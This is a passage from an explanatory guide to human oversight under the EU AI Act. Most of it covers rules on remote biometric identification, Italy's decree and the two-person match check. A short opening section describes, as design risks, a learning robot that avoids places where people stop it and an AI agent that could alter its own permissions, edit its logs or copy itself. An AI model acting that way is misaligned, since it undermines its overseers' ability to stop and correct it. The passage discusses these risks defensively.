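| Insulin pump with fixed dosing rules | No | No, if it controls only the dose |
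| Aid software retrained every quarter | Yes, through gaps in its data | No, it only proposes awards |
| Robot that learns routes by trial and error | Yes, directly | Yes, if it can avoid places where people stop it |
| AI agent that processes benefit claims | Usually only when the provider trains a new version | Yes, if its tools reach its own controls |

High-risk systems do not raise this problem if they only score, sort or recommend and their model stays fixed in use, so an ordinary stop control is enough. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can add interruptions to a finished policy without affecting what it has learned.

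Stopping the retrained aid software can distort its later versions, even though the software will not act to prevent a stop. For example, the authority might halt its proposals for large families for three months while officials assess those cases by hand. If the provider leaves the cases out of the next training round, the new version will learn from fewer large families and may treat them worse. The provider should include the officials' awards in the training data and record that people made them without the software.

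The buyer of a robot that keeps learning should ask how its algorithm handles interruptions. The manufacturer could stop the robot 200 times at the same doorway in a test hall and check whether it has begun to avoid that doorway. If the robot takes a longer route afterwards, it has learned from the stops, even if it has never touched the stop button.

AI agents need the most care because they can combine planning with access to other software. An agent that handles benefit claims needs to read files and draft decisions, but it does not need to change its own permissions, edit its logs or start copies of itself. If the deployer withholds the access needed for those actions and keeps the stop control on a separate system, stopping the agent does not depend on its goals or on how well its developer trained it.

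## Remote biometric identification: what is covered, banned and allowed

Before arranging the two-person check that Article 14(5) will require, a deployer has to find out whether its system counts as remote biometric identification (RBI) and whether it is allowed to use the system. Police are rarely allowed to use live face recognition in public places, no matter how many people confirm the matches.

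### How a face becomes an alert

Suppose police are searching a railway station for an abducted girl whose parents have supplied a photograph of her. Face recognition software finds the face in the photograph and converts its features, such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, into a *template*. The European Commission describes a template as a mathematical representation of a person's most notable features.

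The girl's template goes into a *reference database*, which can hold data on one person or on many. The station's cameras film everyone who passes. The software makes a template of each face and scores its similarity to every entry in the database. If a score passes a set *threshold*, the system raises an *alert*, a report that a person may match an entry.

If the threshold is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, a passing girl who scores 0.86 triggers an alert and one who scores 0.74 does not, though either could be the missing girl. If the police lowered the threshold to 0.70, they would get an alert for both, but also more alerts about other children. An alert therefore means only that the software scored two faces as similar.

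Some systems return a ranked list of candidates instead, which suits a search through old recordings. In one of the Commission's examples, police search their databases for the face of a terrorist caught on video. The system returns a likely match, and the police then need other evidence to confirm the person's identity.

### Identification and verification

The Act's definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text. *Biometric identification* establishes who somebody is by comparing their biometric data with that of many individuals in a database. *Biometric verification* compares one person's data with data provided earlier, for example when somebody unlocks a phone with their face. AESIA's guide defines these terms differently, but the Act's definitions take precedence.

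A phone makes one comparison each time someone unlocks it. If 30,000 people a day pass through the station and the police database has 200 entries, the system makes 6 million comparisons a day, and each could produce a wrong match.

Annex III does not cover systems whose *sole* purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip is therefore not RBI. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission counts it as RBI.

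Biometric data can also come from a person's voice, walk or typing rhythm. Software that tracks someone by a red scarf or number plate uses no biometric data, so it is not remote biometric identification, even if it follows that person across a city.

### What "remote" means

RBI identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". The Commission's draft guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

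| Place | RBI | Not RBI |
|---|---|---|
| Metro station | Ceiling cameras identify passengers as they walk by | Passengers step up to a scanner that replaces their ticket |
| Stadium | After an incident, someone compares recorded faces with a database | Visitors face a scanner at the entrance, which looks for banned fans |
| Police work | Police search a database with a fingerprint from a crime scene | Police search a database with a photograph they took of a suspect in custody |
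| Private building | Police use a security camera's image to identify a burglar | Staff present their faces to open a door |

People are actively involved only if they consciously present themselves to a sensor designed for that purpose. Knowing about the system is not enough, so a sign at the station entrance does not make passengers actively involved.

A system that lets staff open a door with their faces is not remote biometric identification, even if it runs a one-to-many search that compares each face with a list of everyone allowed in.

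Two of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. In one, people who want to enter a fenced-off part of a city square stand in a marked zone and face a scanner that checks them against a list of terrorism suspects. The Commission says this is not RBI because they take part knowingly. But the border gate that checks a criminal database is RBI, even though travellers also face a scanner. Perhaps the difference is that the travellers presented their faces only for the passport check. Until the final guidelines settle this, a deployer with a similar system would be wise to treat it as RBI.

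### Real-time and later identification

Identification is *real-time* if the system captures the data, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rules by holding each picture for a minute before comparing it. It doesn't specify how long a significant delay is.

All other RBI is *post-remote*, or later, identification. The search for the girl is real-time if the police scan faces in the station as people walk past, and later identification if they search yesterday's recordings. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the same equipment may be able to do both. A deployer therefore has to classify each use rather than the camera.

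### The ban on real-time use by police

Article 5 bans real-time RBI for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with a few exceptions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, while the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Osborne Clarke's copy shows no change to the ban in the 2026 amendment.

A publicly accessible place can be privately owned and can restrict entry, so a stadium that sells tickets counts. The ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a business that looks for criminals on its own behalf falls under the high-risk rules instead of the ban.

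Police may use real-time RBI only where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify somebody suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

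Annex II has 16 entries, including murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Shoplifting is not on the list, so police may not scan a shopping street for known shoplifters.

The search for the abducted girl fits the first aim, but the police still have to meet several conditions:

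1. National law must allow this use. The exceptions have no effect in a member state that has not passed its own law, and a state can allow fewer aims than the Act does.
2. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment that covers whom the search may affect.
3. They must register the system in the EU database.
4. They must get authorisation for this particular use from a judicial authority, or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate.
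5. They must keep the search to the time, area and people that are strictly necessary, and use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception to this single-target rule for terrorist threats.
6. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority of each use.

In an urgent case, the police may begin without authorisation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission accepts this only where it was objectively impossible to get authorisation first. After starting, the police must request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

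Registration can also wait in an urgent case, as long as the police complete it without undue delay. The Act makes no such exception for the impact assessment, so a force that might need to find an abducted child this way should complete the assessment in advance.

Even with authorisation, the police may not arrest someone, or take any other decision with an adverse legal effect, based solely on the system's output. This rule already applies, but the two-person check will not apply until December 2027.

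The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that uses RBI to help solve a crime cannot rely on this exclusion, because its purpose is then law enforcement.

### Later identification by police

Article 26(10) covers later identification and will apply from 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment did not change its conditions. A police force that already has such a system may have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system's design stays the same.

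Police will need authorisation to use later identification in an investigation to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence. They can request it beforehand, or without undue delay and no more than 48 hours after they begin. Unlike the 24-hour rule, the 48-hour rule also applies to cases that are not urgent.

Police will not need authorisation for the *initial identification* of a potential suspect if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The Commission distinguishes initial identification from other searches by the question the police want to answer. If officers compare a stabbing suspect's face with a police database to find out who he is, that is initial identification. Once they have identified him, they need authorisation to search recordings from nearby stations to find out where he went.

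Another of the Commission's examples blurs this distinction. Police ask an airport to search its camera system for a man whose picture comes from social media. The Commission counts the first search as initial identification, although its purpose is to find out where he is, and excludes only further searches after a match. A police force in doubt could request authorisation, since it has up to 48 hours to do so.

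Searches for missing people and victims won't need this authorisation either. But police won't be allowed to use later identification in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a particular missing person. The Commission's examples of untargeted use include running face recognition on everyone filmed in a city centre over a weekend to look for offenders, and scanning everyone who attended a demonstration.

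| | Real-time use in public places | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |
| Offences police may investigate | Only those in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offence |
| Authorisation | For every use | For targeted searches for suspects and convicts |
| Latest time to request it | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours of starting |
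| After a refusal | Stop and delete all data and results | Stop and delete the personal data linked to that use |
| Decision based on the output alone | Not allowed if it has an adverse legal effect | Not allowed if it has an adverse legal effect |

After a refusal, the Commission would let the police keep their ordinary reference database and any lawfully obtained recordings, but they would have to delete the matches and biometric profiles made for the search. They will also have to document each use in the police file and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

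### Other permitted uses

Any other RBI system that the law permits is high-risk, whether or not it works in real time. For example, a broadcaster that used face recognition to find politicians in its archive would need overseers, even though it does no police work. Its system would also come under the two-person rule.

Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. The GDPR restricts the processing of biometric data, so a shop that wants to scan every customer must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. Police come under a separate EU directive, which allows biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary and national or EU law authorises it.

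A deployer should also ask where the faces in the reference database came from. Article 5 bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that data protection authorities in the Netherlands and Italy had already imposed large fines on Clearview AI, a face recognition company.

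### Italy's new law

Italy, for example, has used the exceptions in Article 5. Its government approved a decree on 4 August 2026 that allows real-time identification within limits. Police in other member states need to check their own national law, which their government must send to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it.

Italian police previously used their face recognition system, SARI, only on recorded material, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* (2026). They also wanted a live version, but in 2021 Italy's data protection authority declared it unlawful because its design would create an "indiscriminate mass surveillance system", Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports.

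The decree has separate rules for prevention and investigation. *Italian AI Act decrees*, a summary by the technology company noze, says that a public prosecutor authorises preventive use for renewable periods of up to 15 days. For investigations, the police need a judge's authorisation. Police must not keep permanent biometric archives and must delete images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

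Days before the government approved the decree, a Commission spokesperson reminded Italy that real-time identification in public was banned, with narrow exceptions. Eunews (2026) reports that opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother". Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The opposition walked out when a parliamentary committee voted on the text. Cinelli (2026) writes in *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* that the committee wanted the "competent magistrate" to authorise real-time use. The government made some changes before it approved the decree.

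One dispute is about the prosecutor's role. Some members of the governing parties had wanted a judge to authorise preventive use as well. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the decree seems to fit the Act's wording, which requires a "judicial authority". But prosecutors work with the police on criminal cases, so a judge would be a more independent check.

The other dispute is about images that police collect without the required authorisation. Il Sole 24 Ore, a business newspaper, found that the approved draft did not make clear when police could keep them, and warned of a possible loophole. This seems the more serious problem, because the AI Act requires police to delete everything if they start an urgent search and the authority then refuses permission. A national rule that let them keep the images would conflict with that requirement.

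IrpiMedia reported that the decree was still not in force in early September because the government had not published the final text. By 1 October Italy had switched on real-time face recognition, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026).

### Should the EU have banned it completely?

Many people wanted the EU to go further than Article 5. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. Civil society groups also campaigned for a ban, and the European Parliament took the same position in June 2023. National governments wanted exceptions for the police. They and the Parliament compromised that December after three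 days of negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

The case for a full ban starts from the fact that a system has to scan everyone to find the people it is looking for. IrpiMedia describes a reported 2014 test at Rome's Olympic stadium in which a company scanned 22,000 football fans to identify five people. People who expect cameras to recognise them may stay away from a protest, even if they have done nothing wrong.

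The Act's own preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, supports much of this argument. It says real-time identification may make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from exercising their freedom of assembly. It adds that errors can lead to discrimination by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and that police have little opportunity to check a live match before they act. Opponents can fairly ask why the legislators still allowed any exceptions. The preamble justifies them on the grounds that some aims, such as finding a missing person, can outweigh the risks.

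Governments and police forces argue that clear rules can limit the harm while the technology catches dangerous people. The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU and its AI Act, cites results from Croydon, in south London. Fixed live facial recognition cameras there led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before.

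The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence of the cameras' effect, because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. It also doesn't say how many faces the cameras scanned or how many people the police stopped by mistake. Opponents most fear that the cameras will make people stay at home, which is even harder to count because nobody records it.

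The British government plans a law that would let police use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court order to stop a force that breaks the rules. The law would still allow far more than Article 5 does. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for instance, British police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules. An EU police force could not run a live system just to check on registered offenders, because that is not one of the three permitted aims.

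The exceptions in Article 5 are easiest to defend in a case like the abducted girl's, where the police are looking for one person, in one place, for a short time. The Act is more open to criticism for treating later identification so differently, because a protester who fears recognition has little reason to care about the delay. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) has the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?", which is a reasonable question. Police may not scan a protest live to find somebody who sprayed graffiti at an earlier one, but they may film it and search the recording the next day if they already have a suspect and get authorisation.

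Much will depend on whether the authorities that grant permission ever refuse it. For real-time use, national regulators must report each year how many requests these authorities decided and what the outcomes were, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on this information. A high approval rate could mean that police ask only when they have a good case, or that the authorities approve whatever they receive. Somebody will also have to read a sample of the requests to find out which.

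## Checking a biometric match with two people

Even lawful remote biometric identification (RBI) will produce alerts about the wrong people. From 2 December 2027, Article 14(5) will therefore require two people to check a match before the deployer acts on it.

### What Article 14(5) will require

Suppose a flare injures a steward at a football match. The club runs its recordings of the crowd through face recognition software, which compares them with photographs of season-ticket holders and flags one man. (Whether privacy law allows this search is a separate matter.) Under the text that the European Commission publishes, the club may take "no action or decision" based on the identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

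"Action" covers banning the man, and probably also blocking his ticket for Saturday as a precaution or having guards escort him out. It is less clear whether a guard may walk up to him and ask for his name. The club could call this part of the verification, but the guard would still be singling him out in front of other fans, so a cautious club would get both confirmations before approaching him.

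Both reviewers have to confirm the match. If one says yes and the other cannot tell from a blurred picture, the club must not act on the match. It can still ask witnesses to identify who threw the flare.

Competence here means being able to compare faces, a different skill from running the software. Authority should include the power to reject a match without asking a manager, even when the manager is keen to find a culprit.

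The provider has to make the two-person check possible, through the software or a procedure for the deployer. AESIA expects the deployer to include such a procedure in its rules for running the system, adapting the provider's guidance to its own organisation. A line in the manual advising users to double-check matches would hardly be enough, because the measures must ensure that nobody acts on a match before two people have confirmed it.

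### How the wording changed

The European Commission's first version was shorter. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, added two elements in its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), and the final negotiations added a third.

| Version | Who must confirm a match | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
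| Commission proposal, April 2021 | At least two people | None |
| Council position, late 2022 | At least two people, separately | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate |
| Final Act, 2024 | At least two people, separately, with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same |

Under the 2021 wording, two guards could have confirmed a match together at one screen. The word "separately", added later, makes that hard to defend. The competence requirement should stop a club from using whoever is at reception as the second person to confirm a match.

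The 2021 proposal also required the system's logs to identify the people who verified a result, and Article 12 of the final Act keeps this requirement. The logs must also record when the system was in use, which database it searched and which input led to a match.

### What Recital 73 allows

Under Recital 73 of the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two reviewers can come from one or more organisations, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It may be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs.

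A railway company with a single operator on duty at night could send its alerts to another company's control room for the second check. Both companies would need a legal basis for sharing the images, and the second reviewer would need images as good as the operator's.

Using the operator as a reviewer is convenient, but the operator may have seen the similarity score and may know why the person is on the list. A deployer with enough staff would do better to choose two reviewers who know neither.

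The recital's sentence about logs is the easiest to abuse. A log can prove that two accounts clicked "confirm", but not that two people compared the faces. Cigna's doctors also signed each refusal, but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on it. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so two instant clicks would be a poor way to meet the requirement that people verify the match.

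### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement will not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police chief who is short of staff can't waive it without such a law. The Act does not define "disproportionate", so member states may reach different answers for the same kind of search.

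Where a law lifts the two-person requirement, deployers will still need trained overseers, and police may not rely on the system's output alone for a decision with an adverse legal effect. In practice, at least one person has to decide, but no second person has to check their view of the match.

Critics can fairly object that this removes the second check where a mistake does the most harm. A fan might lose his season ticket through the football club's error, but a police error can put someone in a cell, and an error at the border can turn away a person fleeing persecution. Police are also among the main users of the technology. If every member state used the exemption, the rule would mostly apply to football clubs, shops and broadcasters.

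Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, criticised the Council's exemptions for police and migration authorities more generally. They warned that police use of face recognition could lead to people improperly losing their liberty, including through racial profiling. The exemption developed over several drafts. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that one compromise text extended the exemption to the "four-eye principle", a common name for a check by two people.

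The Council of the European Union justified its changes for law enforcement as a whole by the need for an "appropriate level of flexibility", subject to safeguards. Recital 73 likewise refers only to the "specificities" of these fields. Neither gives detailed reasons, but some are easy to supply. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 21 metres during a 15-second check and 168 metres during a two-minute one, by which time a suspect may have left the station. A small border post may have only one officer on duty. An officer on the spot can also ask for an identity card, which is often better evidence than a second person's opinion of a photograph.

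These are good reasons for a narrow exemption in urgent live searches, but they are much weaker for searches through old recordings, where police have up to 48 hours to request authorisation. Recital 73 also undercuts the argument about staff, because it allows the operator to be the first reviewer and someone from another organisation to be the second. A national law could preserve most of the speed and protection by letting one officer keep a suspect in sight, or stop someone in immediate danger, while requiring a second person to confirm the match before an arrest.

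### How well people match strangers' faces

Experiments show that people often can't tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. They tend to assume they can because they easily recognise friends, even in bad photographs.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On other matching tasks they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job.

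Reviewing alerts is probably harder, because the software has already picked out the faces that look most alike. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw lists of similar faces from a large database and had to find the target, if it was there. They made errors in more than half of the cases with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily again did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

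*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared more kinds of specialist. People rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs, from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they did not. The score in the table is the chance that someone rates a pair showing one person as more likely to show one person than a pair showing two. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

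| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons at work | 30 | 0.87 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Best of four algorithms | – | 0.96 |

The face specialists and super-recognisers had up to three months for the task and could use their own tools. A reviewer with a live alert has seconds, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how reviewers will perform. The gap between students and examiners is still large enough that a deployer should care a great deal about who its two reviewers are.

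A short course is unlikely to close that gap. Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested novices and professionals before and after training. Courses of an hour or half a day did not make them more accurate, although 93% of the trainees thought they had improved. A three-day course produced small and inconsistent gains. Deployers should therefore choose reviewers by testing candidates on face matching, rather than assume that a course will make them competent.

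### What happens when reviewers know the verdict

Reviewers tend to move towards an answer they know someone else gave. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the faces in each pair were. Some volunteers rated the pairs without a label, while others first saw a label saying whether the faces matched and were told that it came from a computer or from a person.

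The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs about as well as before, so they were still comparing the faces. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers called them the same.

The most important result for Article 14(5) is that labels from a person and from a computer had the same effect, even though the volunteers trusted people's ability less. Hiding the machine's score would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if the second reviewer could still see the first one's decision.

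The volunteers were not trying to catch a real suspect, and disagreeing with the label could not offend a colleague. Real reviewers might be less influenced by the label because more is at stake, but they might also find it harder to contradict a senior officer than a label on a screen.

### How often the software is wrong

The best software is very accurate with good pictures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests, reported in 2018 that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs. Developers have improved their algorithms since then. But most of the photographs in that test were portraits taken in good light, so the results may not apply to people hurrying through a station.

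The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) tested a live system in more realistic conditions. People on a test list walked past police cameras among ordinary passers-by. At the recommended threshold, the system found 89% of the people on the list. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 entries on the list, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 entries. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it, so police can reduce false alerts by removing people they don't need to find.

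London's Metropolitan Police reported far fewer false alerts in everyday use. In the year to September 2025, its live cameras scanned just over 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts. The force counted 10 of these as false, or roughly one for every 315,000 faces scanned. It made 962 arrests after these deployments. The figures cannot show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias reliably, but larger tests have also found differences between ethnic groups. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false matches for some ethnic groups, and that false positives in database searches were more common for African American women. British tests published in December 2025 examined software that police use to search stored photographs. At a low threshold, it returned false matches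 in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

Accurate software can make reviewers less careful. If only one alert in about 200 is false, as in London, a reviewer can confirm alerts for weeks and be right every time. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent became less careful in a similar situation. A police force with such a low rate of false alerts still needs reviewers who expect to find one.

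### What the second reviewer adds

An invented example shows why it matters whether the two reviewers judge independently. In it, a system scans 50,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. It finds 8 of the 10 and raises 5 false alerts. Only one passer-by in 10,000 triggers a false alert, but 5 of the 13 alerts (38%) are wrong because so few people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false alerts. The expected number of false identifications is:

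*false alerts × share the first reviewer confirms × share of those the second also confirms*

If the reviewers judge independently, they let through an average of 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 false identifications a day, or one in every five such days. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with 80% of wrong confirmations, the average is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, four times as many. A single reviewer would let through 1, so adding the second prevents only a fifth of the false identifications.

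The check also loses some real matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of them and the two decide independently, about 6.5 of the 8 remain (8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| Procedure | False identifications | Real matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5 | 8 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 7.2 |
| Two reviewers, independent | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Two reviewers, the second follows the first | 0.8 | At most 7.2 |
| Two reviewers, and a third who decides if they disagree | 0.5 | 7.8 |

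The last row assumes that the third reviewer is as good as the others and judges independently. This type of review finds more wanted people than any other in the table, but produces over twice as many false identifications as the strict two-person rule. Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so a deployer could argue that two votes out of three are enough. Whether finding more wanted people justifies the extra false identifications depends on what happens after a match. It may be reasonable when the police are looking for an abducted child and would only speak to the person identified. When a fan faces a lifetime ban, it seems better to leave the match unconfirmed if the first two reviewers disagree.

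Independence is also harder to achieve than the simple formula suggests. Two reviewers who never speak can make the same mistake because two people really do look alike. Suppose one of the five false alerts is a near-double whom each reviewer confirms 80% of the time, while the other four are easy and each reviewer confirms only 5% of them. On average, a reviewer still wrongly confirms 20% of false alerts. But the expected number of false identifications is now:

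*0.8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.65*

That is more than three times the 0.2 from the simple calculation, although neither reviewer knew what the other thought. Hiding the verdicts protects the near-double only a little. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes. The same is true of adding a second human who looks at the same blurred picture. Evidence of another kind would help, such as a tattoo, a travel record or proof that the person was somewhere else.

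### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, a theft he had not committed.

An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a poor image from the shop's security camera through face recognition software and passed on an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as a lead. Detroit police then put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the recording.

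Two people had therefore looked at the match before the arrest, but the line-up that seemed to confirm it added almost no new evidence. The contractor was comparing the line-up with the same recording that had produced the lead. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in that recording, so he was likely to stand out among five others it had not selected.

This case is a reason not to treat just any two opinions as a check, though it did not test Article 14(5), which does not apply in the United States. Neither person was a trained second reviewer in the Act's sense, and two examiners working separately under good conditions might have rejected the match or asked for a better picture.

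Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Under the settlement, its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Article 14(5) requires two people to check a match but doesn't require any evidence beyond the images, so Detroit's rule better guards against arresting someone who closely resembles the suspect.

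### A procedure that keeps the reviewers apart

Clause 5.8 of the draft oversight standard covers RBI. DIN published the draft in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so its wording may still change. The left-hand column below gives the clause's five headings, from DIN's table of contents. The right-hand column lists suggested practices that would fit them, though the finished standard may require more or different ones.

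| Heading in clause 5.8 | A practice that would fit |
|---|---|
| Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs | Guards receive nothing until two reviewers have confirmed the alert |
| Review process and interface requirements | Both reviewers see the original images side by side and can answer "cannot tell" |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Neither reviewer sees the other's verdict or the similarity score before answering |
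| Documentation requirements | The log keeps both verdicts, including rejections |
| Manual reviewer competency requirements | Reviewers pass a face-matching test before they start and repeat it regularly |

**Blocking unreviewed alerts.** The software should send an unreviewed alert only to the reviewers' screens. If it also appears on a guard's phone marked "pending", some guards will act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist for EU institutions, EDPS (2026), calls for more formalised and "fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people's rights is high. To fail safely, an alert should expire if a reviewer doesn't answer, and never go through by default.

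Both reviewers should get every alert. If the second reviewer gets only the alerts that the first has confirmed, they will soon realise that each one already has a "yes", and hiding the verdict achieves nothing. In the example with 13 alerts, sending every alert to both reviewers takes 26 reviews instead of about 21. At two minutes each, the whole day's checking takes 52 minutes, although the reviewers have to be available whenever an alert arrives.

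Both reviewers will still know that the software flagged the faces as similar. The deployer can weaken this clue by mixing in pairs that the software did not flag. It should also leave out information unrelated to the face. A reviewer who reads "wanted for murder" may feel safer confirming the match, or may demand more certainty.

The similarity score can be useful after both reviewers have answered. Phillips and colleagues found that combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. This worked because the examiner and the algorithm had judged separately. A deployer could therefore reveal the score at the end and recheck any match that both reviewers confirmed but that scored barely above the threshold. The deployer should not use a high score to override a reviewer.

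**Settling disagreement.** If the reviewers disagree, the deployer should take no action unless its written procedure provides for a third reviewer. The third reviewer should see the alert as if it were new, without learning that the others disagreed. If the first two discuss the case, the more senior or more confident one could win the argument for that reason alone. If they do talk, the system should first lock their original answers so that nobody can later change a "no" and a "yes" into two confirmations.

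New evidence settles a dispute better than more opinions do. The football club might have a second camera that filmed the man from the front, or a ticket record showing that he sat at the other end of the stadium. The reviewers can then judge any new picture separately, as they did the first.

**Giving the reviewers time and independence.** The law firm DLA Piper says a human reviewer needs independence, time, information, authority and competence. It also warns that an internal process may treat a recommendation as the default decision. Rejecting a match should take no more effort or explanation than confirming one, as with the aid official's overrides. The second reviewer should preferably not report to the first, since a junior guard may guess what the shift leader thinks even without seeing the shift leader's verdict.

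**Recording both checks.** For each alert, the log should hold the images as the reviewers saw them, the database entry, each reviewer's identity and answer, and the times. It should also keep rejected alerts, because they show which pairs of reviewers always agree and which people on the list repeatedly trigger false alerts. The companion draft standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has separate headings for "Natural persons involved in review", the reference database and the input data.

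That draft would also require longer storage where the harm could be irreversible, until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Deployers otherwise only have to keep logs for six months, so a fan who learns of his ban in May and appeals when the next season's tickets go on sale could find that the club has already deleted the two verdicts.

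## Testing whether oversight works

To find out whether its overseers would notice a wrong output, an organisation has to show them outputs it knows to be wrong and count how many they correct. It can train them, give them enough time and log every decision without learning this.

Written rules are a poor substitute for such a test because reviewers may not follow them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, looked at employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and choose the candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager is trained to review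 everyone but concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them, so the software in effect decides whom to reject.

### Checklists and experiments

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether overseers have had adequate training, whether they have been told about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button.

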